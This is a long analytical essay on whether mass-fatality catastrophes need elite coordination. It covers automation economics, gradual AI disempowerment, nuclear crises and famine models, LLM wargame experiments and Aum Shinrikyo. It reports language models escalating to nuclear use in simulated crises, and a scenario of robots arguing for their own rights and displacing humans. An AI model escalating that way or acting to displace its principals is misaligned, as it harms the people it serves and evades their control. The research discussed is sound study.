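Take two states of equal size, each spending a share $s$ of its output on supporting people and growing at a rate $g$ a year. One of them stops all support and can now put its whole output into arms and machines. The other has only the fraction $1-s$ left for those purposes. It will have as much as its rival has now once its economy has grown by a factor of $1/(1-s)$, which takes

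$$T = \frac{1}{g}\ln\frac{1}{1-s}$$

years. This is the lead that the first state gains by stopping.

With $g = 0.3$, the lead is about three years if $s = 0.6$ and about two months if $s = 0.05$. The higher value of $s$ is roughly labour's share of American output. Consumer spending is a larger share, around 70%, but much of it goes on things people don't need to survive.

Even at the higher figure, $s = 0.6$, the state that stops supporting its people has only 2.5 times as much to spend as its rival. A tenfold advantage would require $s = 0.9$. The author's claim of a many-fold advantage looks stronger if one compares only military budgets. A state that spends 3% of its output on its armed forces, and then adds the 60% that used to support people, has 21 times its old military budget. But a threatened rival could put its other 40% into arms without starving anyone, and the ratio would fall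 back towards 2.5.

The lead shrinks further if output grows while the cost of supporting people stays fixed. The share of output spent on support then falls as $s_0e^{-gt}$, so the state that keeps paying catches up in $\ln(1+s)/g$ years, sooner than if the share stayed constant.

| Years of growth at $g = 0.3$ | Output, compared with the start | Share needed for support | Lead gained by stopping then |
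|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 60% | 19 months |
| 5 | 4.5 | 13% | 5 months |
| 10 | 20 | 3% | 5 weeks |
| 15 | 90 | 0.7% | 8 days |

A government under pressure therefore has a much less risky option than killing anyone. It can freeze living standards while the economy grows, so that supporting its people takes a shrinking share of output. Starving the population after ten years of this would gain the government five weeks, and would risk an uprising or a mutiny by any human officers it still had.

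The state that stops supporting its people could reinvest the savings instead of spending them, and its lead could then keep growing. Suppose growth compounds continuously at a rate proportional to the share of output a state reinvests, and both states reinvest everything they do not spend on people. If support always takes 60% of output and the state that pays for it grows at 30% a year, the state that stops grows at 75%. After five years its economy is more than nine times as large as the other state's. If support always takes 5%, the growth rates are 31.6% and 30%, and it takes about 44 years for one economy to become twice the size of the other.

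If the cost of support is fixed, however, the gap does not keep widening, even with full reinvestment. The state that pays for support starts with a fraction $1-s$ of its rival's surplus, and the two surpluses then grow at the same rate. The rival's lead is again $T$, where $g$ is now the growth rate of a state that reinvests everything.

So the argument depends less on how much it costs to support people today than on whether that cost grows as fast as output. It could if voters demanded a constant share of the new wealth, or if food and housing required resources that machines also use. Forethought's equation for accelerating growth, in which an economy twice as large grows twice as fast, also makes small initial differences in size matter more. If one economy started 5% smaller than another, it would be about a sixth of the other's size by the time the larger one had grown a hundredfold.

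### Nuclear weapons and inertia

A state that falls behind risks being destroyed only if its rival can turn the lead into conquest. A commenter on the post points out that drones may beat guns in battle without being better strategic weapons than nuclear bombs, so a great power with fewer drones could still retaliate. The author replied that the first nations to reach this stage will all be nuclear powers. That seems to support the commenter's point, because the post's argument relies on nuclear weapons to deter attacks on the first mover, and they would also deter the first mover from invading a nuclear-armed state that still fed its people.

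Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future*, suggests that a nuclear-armed coalition with 5% of world output might have real leverage over one with the other 95%. He also points to North Korea, whose political influence is far greater than its economy would suggest. But most states have no nuclear weapons, and the commenter worries that this kind of competition would push them all to acquire some. Deterrence can also fail, and a state that learned to block nuclear missiles might not need a great economic advantage to conquer the world. A 2.5-to-1 advantage lasting for years could pay for a lot of missile defence, but a five-week lead could not.

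The same commenter thinks inertia alone would probably stop states from actively killing their populations to reclaim the resources. There is some evidence for this. Assadi observes that many practices survive even though they seem to put countries at a disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. Rich countries also spend about 8% of output on public pensions, mostly for people who will never work again, and no state that spends less has conquered them as a result.

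Assadi gives two reasons why this slack may not last. First, technology now changes so fast that competition has little time to favour one kind of institution before conditions change again, but slower progress would give it more time. Second, countries can survive despite their disadvantages because they are far above subsistence, but population growth could eventually use up that surplus. Neither reason suggests that states would start killing their people soon after automation.

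### Gradual disempowerment

Inertia protects people better against a sudden decision to kill them than against a long series of small decisions that each slightly reduce their influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that such a series could end in human extinction even if nobody planned it and no AI system seized power.

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy and cooperative even when nobody is pushing them to. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society has had it. As AI replaced people, it would weaken both their deliberate influence and the systems' dependence on them.

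People spend their wages, and firms produce what they buy. If AI does the work, the money by default goes elsewhere, and firms produce for whoever receives it. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose to competitors that don't. The change may even begin before AI can do the work, because people who expect AI to take over an occupation have less reason to train for it.

A state depends on its citizens for taxes, for soldiers and police who may refuse an order, and for officials who apply the law with some discretion. An AI-run state could tax AI profits, predict protests and stop them before they grew, and write laws too complicated for citizens to follow. The usual analogy is the *resource curse*, the tendency of states that depend on oil revenue to neglect education, infrastructure and freedom because their rulers do not need a productive population. *The three main doctrines on the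 future of AI* (2025) describes an *intelligence curse* that might work the same way in automated economies.

Kulveit and colleagues treat cultural ideas as things that spread or die out, somewhat like living species. An ideology that destroyed its believers used to limit its own spread, because it needed living people to carry it. If AI systems can also carry and improve ideas, an ideology hostile to humans could survive the loss of its human followers.

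Each of these losses makes the others harder to repair. If a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy food again, but they now depend on a government that does not need them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. The economy serves people only as long as the state does, and competition with other states pushes the state to rely on AI for defence and administration. Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend some of those profits on changing laws and public opinion.

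Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people may live comfortably but no longer direct the world, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Only absolute disempowerment could become a catastrophe that kills most of humanity. The paper describes two ways people who live comfortably could end up there. Machines might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or firms might stop maintaining the supply chains people need because other business is more profitable.

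### Farmland for machines

Critch and Tsimerman illustrate unintentional omnicide with a story of this kind. In it, AI handles most business correspondence by 2026, and humanoid robots become common as assistants from 2027. People befriend the robots, many of which argue eloquently for their own rights. Some countries grant those rights and let AI systems stand for office. In 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons, pledging to give their earnings to charity. They soon do nearly all the work and become the main consumers, then the majority of the electorate.

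In region after region, farming becomes less profitable than covering the land with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines. Food runs short, and pollution that is harmless to machines rises. People protest, but they have little money and few votes. Machines kill those who turn to violence, and within a few years most of the others die of hunger or other side effects of the machine economy.

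Many of the machines' gains in the story would require human consent. Legislatures in many countries would have to let robots own property and vote, and any of them could refuse. Governments could also forbid converting farmland, as many already restrict building on it. Crops cover only a little over a tenth of the world's land, and deserts are often better places for solar panels.

But the earlier arithmetic is also least reassuring for land, because the supply of land cannot grow a hundredfold with output. If machines used 1% of the world's land and their use grew at the same 30% a year, they would need all of it in about fifteen years. The price of land would rise long before that, and so would the cost of feeding people. Suppose that land and energy made up a tenth of the original cost of support, and that their cost grew as fast as output. Support would then always take at least 6% of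 output, and a state that stopped providing it would always gain at least two and a half months. A government that protected its farms would therefore be at a lasting disadvantage to a rival that did not.

Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's estimate of a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction, with the last survivors most likely dying in the 2040s. The estimate is his personal judgement, and the scenario does not by itself explain why so many governments would let their citizens go hungry.

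### Would people let it happen?

The Prague philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, thinks that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out most of what people do when they see a threat coming. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. They can also act on an expectation before it comes true, as depositors do when they withdraw their money because they expect a bank to fail. Fear of losing control to AI might therefore cause major social conflict well before AI makes strikes useless.

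The possibility of public resistance is a good objection to any forecast of a smooth decline. It is less reassuring about the race between states, because a movement that slows automation in one country does not slow it elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to keep their people in control, the strongest economies may be those where people have the least say. Resistance would have to succeed in all the leading countries, or in one that could deter the others.

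Governments may have to act early to keep supporting their people. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI agents, answers fears of disempowerment by noting that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. That is true at first, and *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing AI while people still have that power, before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. A tax passed in time could keep people fed for as long as the state chose to enforce it.

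Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, challenges this idea more directly in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital, and AI can invest it for them. Davidson accepts that only a small fraction of people would own much, but he sees no reason why the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would compete so hard that they lost control themselves, especially with truthful AI advisers to warn them. They would also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Davidson guesses that if AI does what its users want, the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

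One commenter replied that living on capital is riskier than living on wages, because a worker who loses their savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. Another noted that leaders who could gain by cooperating may still fail to agree on how to divide the gains. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, said on Robert Wiblin's podcast that the English aristocracy owned all the land and had all the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. But a commenter on Davidson's essay pointed out that kings gave up power under pressure, since Parliament beheaded one and the fate of others persuaded their successors to give way.

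Davidson's argument that leaders would stay in control does little to show that everyone else would survive. It could still be a catastrophe if only a few dozen people out of eight billion kept their power. More relevantly, he thinks it would be very cheap to support everyone now alive and to let each person have as many as eight children, although stricter limits would be necessary later. One commenter agreed that the powerful could easily afford this but expected them to prefer another use for the resources, such as AI systems that simulate the best of humanity. Leaders would then have to value that use above the lives of their own citizens, which is a much stronger assumption than indifference.

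### What could stop the competition

Assadi, who wrote his paper at the Centre for the Governance of AI, asks when competition determines the future against nearly everyone's wishes, an outcome he calls an *evolutionary future*. His historical example is the rise of farming. Early farmers were worse nourished and more diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each piece of land, had larger populations and tended to win territorial fights with them. Thousands of years later nearly everyone farmed, although nobody had chosen that for humanity. Competition favoured societies with more people in that case, but full automation might remove that advantage.

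Assadi thinks any of three conditions could prevent such a future:

- **A world government** could ban practices that bring a competitive advantage and that people do not want.
- **Strong multilateral coordination** could let separate states enforce the same restraint on one another, as they did when they phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.
- **A strong defensive advantage** could let a state ignore its competitors without losing control of its own future. Before ships could reach them, some islanders kept their way of life for this reason, whatever happened on the continents.

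If competition decides the future whenever all three are absent, the probability of an evolutionary future, $E$, has a lower bound:

$$P(E) \ge P(\text{no } W)\,P(\text{no } M \mid \text{no } W)\,P(\text{no } D \mid \text{no } W, \text{no } M),$$

where $W$ is a world government, $M$ is multilateral coordination and $D$ is a defensive advantage. Assadi supplies no numbers. Someone who gave the three conditions chances of 30%, 40% and 30%, each assuming that the earlier ones had failed, would get a bound of about 29%. To bring it below 5% with equal chances, each would have to be about 63%. But an evolutionary future need not be lethal, or even bad, so this is no estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

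States often fail to coordinate because they hide their strength or cannot commit to keeping a promise. An agreement to keep feeding people would be easier to maintain in some ways. Mass starvation is harder to hide than a weapons laboratory, and states would lose little by waiting for proof of a violation if it gave the violator a lead of only a few weeks, though they might not dare to wait if the lead were three years. An early agreement to limit the resources that competition requires, for instance by limiting automated armies, would be more valuable but harder to check. As an example of the difficulty, Assadi cites the winner of a 2015 programming contest, who wrote software for inspecting nuclear warheads that looked sound to someone reading the code but could pass off an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead.

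Coordination also requires the parties to dislike where the race is taking them, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out in his 2025 talk "Can goodness compete?" When competition leaves every participant worse off, they all have a reason to agree to stop. But some values may be at a disadvantage even when competition doesn't leave everyone worse off, and Carlsmith suggests that a commitment to protect "frail biological humans" could be one of them. A power that cared only about growth would have no reason to sign a treaty that slowed it down, so others would have to prevent such a power from arising or contain it.

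World government would deal with that power most thoroughly, but it would also remove the rivals that the blocking claim depends on. If its rulers turned against the population, no foreign state could object. A strong defensive advantage carries less of this danger because several powers would remain, and none would have to trust another. It would not protect people from their own government, but the government could no longer use foreign competition as an excuse.

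## War between nuclear powers

In a nuclear war, each side would try to destroy the other, and neither would need the other's consent. If rivals could end up in a full-scale nuclear war without a common plan, and that war could kill more than half of humanity, then the claim that such a catastrophe requires prior agreement among elites or governments would be false, even without AI. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 is the best evidence about how such a war might start.

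### Cuba, October 1962

Efforts to put atomic energy under international control had failed in the 1940s, and by 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union could each kill tens of millions of the other's people. The United States had stationed nuclear missiles in Turkey. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly sent missiles to Cuba to narrow the American lead in nuclear weapons and to protect Fidel Castro's government from invasion. An American spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October. President John F. Kennedy responded with a naval blockade, while his military chiefs pressed for air strikes and an invasion.

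Kennedy could have started a war by taking their advice, and he did not know what weapons an invasion force would face. According to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022), a collection of declassified documents, Soviet nuclear warheads were in Cuba from 4 October to 1 December, and American intelligence never detected them there. Some were for short-range weapons that Soviet troops could have fired at a landing force. The officer in charge of the warheads later said that using such weapons would have been "the beginning of the end".

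People far below Kennedy and Khrushchev could also have started a war. On Saturday 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's permission, killing the pilot. Another U-2 got lost near the North Pole and strayed over Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear-armed missiles went to protect it. Kennedy remarked that there was "always some SOB who doesn't get the word". *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (Blanton 2022) describes the day as a cascade of human errors that nearly started a world war by accident.

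The closest call may have been aboard the Soviet submarine B-59. Burr and Blanton (2002), in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, explain that American ships dropped signalling charges to force it to the surface, and that the Navy did not know the Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2012) describe extreme heat and equipment breakdowns on these submarines. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on B-59, gave his account at a Moscow conference in 1997, and the National Security Archive later released it. He said that after the submarine surfaced, American aircraft flew low over it with searchlights on and guns firing. The lights blinded the captain, Valentin Savitsky, who thought he was under attack. According to History News Network's *Newly Translated Documents Give Fuller Picture of Nuclear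 Danger*, Savitsky panicked and came close to launching the nuclear torpedo before Arkhipov calmed things down.

Another man on board remembered the argument taking place underwater, and other Soviet submariners doubted that Savitsky ever meant to fire. One torpedo would not have killed billions of people by itself, because Kennedy would still have had to decide how to respond. But the decision to fire the first nuclear weapon of a world war may have depended on two or three exhausted officers who had no agreement with the Americans.

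Contact between the rivals contributed a great deal to the settlement. Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged letters throughout the crisis, and on the evening of 27 October the president's brother Robert met the Soviet ambassador. Robert Kennedy promised that the United States would not invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles, and added privately that the American missiles in Turkey would be removed within a few months. Khrushchev announced the next morning that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba. Neither leader could have proposed this trade in public, and President Kennedy hid the part about Turkey even from many of his advisers.

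Contact between Kennedy and Khrushchev does not alone explain why the Cuban missile crisis ended without nuclear war, because both men feared such a war and were looking for a way out. Their communication was also slow. One of Khrushchev's letters took about half a day to reach Kennedy, and the two governments set up a direct line the following year. Letters between the two leaders also could not have helped the Soviet submarine B-59, which could not receive Moscow's radio messages while it hid underwater.

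The Cuban missile crisis is good evidence for the prevention claim. Kennedy and Khrushchev coordinated after the danger had begun, and war might well have followed if they had not. It is harder to say whether rivalry raised or lowered the risk. It led the two countries to place missiles in Cuba and Turkey, but fear of each other's remaining missiles then helped persuade them to withdraw them.

### A false alarm in 1983

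A later near miss involved no contact between the rivals. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Relations were unusually bad because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, and he told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

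Petrov could not have launched anything himself. If he had reported an attack, other people would have had a few minutes to decide whether to believe it, and they might also have had doubts. An arms agreement could have given them more time, for instance by removing the missiles that could reach them fastest, but that night the only safeguard was the judgement of people on one side.

### How many people would die

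Bombs alone would probably not kill more than half of humanity, and famine is the larger danger. Burning cities would produce soot. If enough of it rose into the stratosphere, where rain cannot wash it out, it would block sunlight for years and ruin harvests even in countries that took no part in the war.

A team led from Rutgers University published the best-known estimate of this famine in *Nature Food* in 2022. The researchers started with six amounts of soot, each matched to a possible war. They used a climate model to calculate the resulting temperature, rainfall and sunlight, and fed the results into models of the world's main crops and sea fisheries. They then worked out how many calories each country would have in the second year after the war, after people had eaten the stored food.

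| War | Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used on cities | Killed directly (millions) | Without food by the end of year two (millions) | Share of the population studied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 | 255 | 4% |
| India and Pakistan | 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 | 1,426 | 21% |
| India and Pakistan | 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 | 2,512 | 37% |
| United States and its allies against Russia | 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 | 5,341 | 80% |

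In the largest war, croplands cool by almost 15°C at the worst point, and the calories they produce fall by about 90%. Only this war passes the threshold for a catastrophe. It directly kills about 5% of the population, so that conclusion depends almost entirely on deaths from famine.

The famine figures assume that international food trade stops, half of all animal feed goes to humans, and each country keeps as many of its people alive as it can on a minimum diet. They count the people who would then have nothing to eat. Some of these assumptions may make the toll too high. The team left out greenhouses, hardier crops and foods that need little sunlight, such as mushrooms. But it also left out radioactive contamination and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would make the famine worse.

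Cooperation after the war could also save many people. In the model, everyone could survive even with 47 million tonnes of soot if the world shared its food equally, gave all animal feed to humans and wasted nothing. Without trade, the same harvests would leave 2.5 billion people with no food. With 150 million tonnes of soot, sharing could not keep everyone alive.

The amount of soot is the most disputed number. The team took it from earlier work on how much would burn, and did not simulate the fires. Researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated one in 2018 and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it. Critics replied that the researchers had chosen an area with too little to burn. Large forest fires in Canada and Australia have since sent smoke high into the stratosphere, which supports the theory's claim that smoke can rise that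 far, but that smoke contained at most about 0.02 million tonnes of soot, and the largest war in the model would need 7,500 times as much.

Even a moderate error in the soot estimate would matter. Linear interpolation between the last two rows of the table suggests that famine would kill half of the population at about 80 million tonnes of soot. If the largest war produced half the assumed 150 million tonnes, the famine would fall slightly short of a catastrophe as defined here, though it would still be the worst disaster in history.

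Congress asked the US National Academies to review the evidence, but their report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), did not settle the dispute. They found major uncertainties and data gaps at every stage from the explosions to the effects on society, and recommended that the government fund systematic comparisons between models. They did not assess radioactive fallout. Uncertainty is greatest about the fires and how people would behave afterwards, and the National Academies warn that it accumulates from one stage to the next. For example, if each of three stages could be wrong by a factor of two, the final answer could be wrong by a factor of eight.

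The committee also wanted researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes, according to the Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) still describes scientists as divided. A nuclear war that killed most of humanity is therefore a serious possibility, but less certain than the figure of five billion suggests.

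### Red lines that trigger one another

Critch and Tsimerman describe a war in which, unlike in 1962 and 1983, nobody has time to hesitate. In their scenario, robots make each country more self-sufficient, so governments trade less and have less to lose from a conflict. Millions of drones, too numerous and too fast for human commanders to direct, replace soldiers along disputed borders. Leaders who want to look tough during negotiations write "red lines" into the drones' software. If anyone crosses one, the drones attack at once.

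These attacks are excessive, so a response to a minor violation crosses one of the enemy's more serious red lines and sets off a larger attack in return. Leaders find it hard to switch the system off, and doing so would make them look weak to voters. The fighting spreads until it kills almost everyone.

Whether such a chain of attacks dies out depends on both sides' rules together. Suppose each attack by state A provokes $u$ attacks by state B on average, and each attack by B provokes $v$ by A. If A attacks once, the average total is

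$$1 + u + uv + u^2v + \dots = \frac{1+u}{1-uv},$$

as long as $uv$ is less than 1. With $u = v = 0.9$, the total is 10 attacks. If A then tightens its rules so that $v$ rises to 1.05, the total is about 35. If B does the same, $uv$ passes 1 and the average has no limit. Neither change looks dramatic, and neither government can calculate the danger without knowing the other's secret rules. On the other hand, a cautious state can contain a reckless one. With $v = 2$ and $u = 0.4$, the chain still stops after 7 attacks on average.

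Critch and Tsimerman do not explain how the drones fighting over borders near the end of their scenario would kill people in countries far from any front. Nuclear weapons would be the obvious means, if a drone attack damaged a country's missiles or warning systems and its leaders decided to launch while they still could. The earlier part of the scenario is more convincing. Each government approves its own red lines in peacetime, for defensive reasons, and nobody has to approve the war.

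Leaders might also automate a red line to make their threat more credible, since an enemy may doubt that a human would carry it out. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental research suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they leave humans less control. Reducing human control would remove the chance for someone like Arkhipov or Petrov to intervene.

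Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, 2026). The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. Such promises are useful, but this scenario begins with conventional drones, which the promises do not cover. They also allow AI to advise the humans who decide.

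### Language models in simulated crises

Several researchers have tested what that advice might look like by putting language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary countries. An early paper, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), found that all five models it tested escalated to some degree, and that in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

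Payne, of King's College London, ran a more elaborate version with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two models at a time played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announcement. There were 21 games, with 329 turns in total. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened or carried out something worse. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the enemy.

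GPT-5.2 lost every game that had no deadline and used nuclear weapons in 17% of them. When games had a deadline, it won three quarters of them and used nuclear weapons in every one.

All-out nuclear war happened three times in Payne's games, but a model chose it only once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action, and a rule that simulates accidents escalated it to all-out war. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises Payne for sometimes describing these two cases as if the model had been willing to go that far. The game ended immediately, so the model could not explain the mistake to the other side, as Kennedy and Khrushchev could have tried to do.

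The scoring probably matters more. Whichever side escalated further in a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap, and enough territory won the game. A side that made a concession therefore lost territory and could only hope that the opponent would also hold back. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding and that newer models may behave differently.

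League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a very different result. In their game, models played two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute and could propose any move. The models avoided war, even after League and Dawson gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. League and Dawson then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear. They suspect that the goals of a game cause escalation more than any tendency in the models does, but they ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which explanation is right.

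The largest test suggests that models show restraint, at least in single decisions. Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 151 crisis and arms-control scenarios, varying the countries and wording, and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. They chose nuclear threats more often, from 8% to 22% of the time depending on the model. When a model got the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases, and in 24% it chose a nuclear option on some attempts but not others. The test has no human answers for comparison, and a single multiple-choice question leaves out the negotiation in a real crisis.

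A small chance of nuclear use per decision can add up to a large one over a crisis. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns, so the two sides together made about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nuclear weapons would be used in nearly half of the games. Reaching Payne's 95% would take a chance of about 9% per choice.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models in a game that removed the fear of retaliation. The models advised a nuclear power whose opponent had no nuclear weapons, and launching guaranteed victory. Five of them recommended a launch in most runs even when their side was already winning easily. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 40% of runs in English but never in Japanese. When Touchent kept the question in English but told the model which language to reason in, it recommended a launch in 93% of runs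 when told to use English and 37% when told to use Japanese.

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these experiments. It launched in at least 93% of Touchent's runs, used nuclear weapons in between a sixth and all of Payne's games, depending on the deadline, and chose them in under 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. These results vary too much for a government to predict from any one of them how the model would behave in a real crisis. *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* argues that no wargame run with language models should influence policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit. Treaties face a similar problem because, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), nobody has a method for verifying whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

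An experiment in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) bears more directly on whether contact between rivals helps. Copies of four models played 320 rounds of a simple game in which each player repeatedly chose to attack or do nothing. A player did best by launching a surprise attack, but both did better at peace than when they attacked each other. War broke out in 65% of the ordinary two-player games, but in only 42.5% when players could send each other non-binding messages. When they knew exactly when the game would end, war broke out in every game.

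With three players, the rate of war rose to 81.3%. The increase may be mostly arithmetic. If two players produce war in 65% of games and each decides independently, each attacks in about 41% of games, and three such players would produce war in 79%. This estimate is rough because the models differ in aggressiveness, but the problem is the same as in the unilateralist's curse, since each additional power is another that might attack. Chupilkin does not claim that states would behave like the models.

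### Whether deterrence has worked

Nuclear deterrence is the best evidence for the view that rivalry protects us. The only country to use nuclear weapons in war did so in 1945, when nobody could retaliate. Since the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, no state has used one in war, and nuclear powers have avoided full-scale wars with each other. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that this is because leaders become very careful when a mistake could destroy their country.

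A rival with nuclear weapons lowers $p$, the chance that anyone wants to attack in the first place. It does little to raise $b$, because it usually cannot block an attack. Payne's models showed little of this caution, since opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear moves, but the game rewarded escalation. Kennedy and Khrushchev, who had much more to lose, backed down.

Deterrence gives less protection against mistakes. Savitsky may have nearly fired because he thought the war had already started, and the fear of starting a war wouldn't restrain someone who believes that. Two large arsenals make war less likely, but they also make any war that does happen much larger. Cities would burn on both sides instead of one, and the additional soot could make the war a catastrophe for everybody else.

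The long record of survival is also weaker evidence than it seems. Payne calls the problem survivorship bias, because people can study only the crises that ended without nuclear war. Humanity would have a 92% chance of surviving 80 years if the annual chance of a war that killed everyone were 0.1%, and a 20% chance if it were 2%. Survival would normally favour the lower figure by more than four to one, but anyone who checks the record must be alive to do so, and will find that humanity survived whichever figure is correct. On this reasoning, survival favours neither figure. Some philosophers reply that being alive at all is more likely if the risk was low, which would restore the evidence.

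The effect is smaller for a war that leaves survivors. Suppose it killed 80% of humanity, as in the largest war in the famine study, and the population did not recover. If the annual risk of such a war were 2%, about 55% of the people alive after 80 years, counted across all possible histories, would live in a world that had avoided it. If the risk were 0.1%, about 98% would. Living in a world that has avoided the war therefore favours the lower risk by a little under two to one.

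Near misses have the same bias. If there had been five, each with an even chance of ending in a war that killed everyone, humanity would have survived all five only 3% of the time. Yet any historian alive to write about them would find five cases in which someone kept calm. The stories of Arkhipov and Petrov therefore show that such people exist, but not how often one will be present during a crisis.

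Smaller events give better evidence, because many people would have survived to record them. No one has used a nuclear weapon on a battlefield, and the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a long conventional war. Nuclear powers have fought each other on a smaller scale, as the Soviet Union and China did over their border in 1969 and India and Pakistan did in Kashmir in 1999. Other things, such as the memory of the Second World War, may have contributed to this restraint, but nuclear powers do seem unusually careful with one another when their leaders have time to think.

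## A small group with a biological weapon

Nuclear deterrence relies on leaders having countries to lose. A sect that wants the world to end has much less at stake, and its victims may not know whom to retaliate against. If such a group could kill most of humanity with a disease, a few dozen people at most would have to agree to it, without the consent of any government.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried something close to this in the 1990s. It grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara opened in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, it had about 4,000 members in 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995, along with two dozen properties and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another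 senior member was a medical doctor.

Asahara first taught that his followers could avert a coming apocalypse, then that they alone would survive it, and finally that they should cause it. The last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary elections, when the sect ran an expensive campaign and won hardly any votes.

Between 1990 and 1993, members of the sect repeatedly released what they hoped were biological weapons in and around Tokyo, including at the parliament, the Imperial Palace and an airport. No one is known to have fallen ill, even among the members who accidentally exposed themselves. The sect did more harm with the nerve agent sarin, which it released in the Tokyo underground on 20 March 1995, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500, according to *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 1999). Across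 all its attacks and murders, the sect killed dozens of people. A catastrophe as defined here would kill about a hundred million times as many.

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) reconstructs the sect's biological programme from interviews with former members, some of them on death row. Much of what outsiders know about the programme comes from those interviews. The sect probably never possessed a dangerous biological agent, and Bleek thinks that even if it had, it would have failed at one of several later stages. Its specialists had degrees but little practical experience, and Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, stressed at the study's launch that biology requires a "hands-on feel" that chemistry does not.

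CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that contrast, and it fits the sect's record, but the sect also worked badly. Members dropped projects quickly, followed Asahara's whims and spent time on plasma guns and earthquake machines. They avoided ordinary suppliers because they feared detection. About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the attacks themselves, which protected the secret but probably limited the skills they could draw on. After repeated failures, Asahara came to suspect that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

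The Japanese police could have stopped the sect, and in 1990 they accidentally interrupted its weapons work when they arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The sect expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, and it did not revive the biological programme until 1992. In 1993, neighbours complained about a stench from one of its buildings. Police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the underground attack. Rivalry between states hardly mattered, although the sect bought a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union. Better coordination between police forces might have helped, since the sect operated in several countries.

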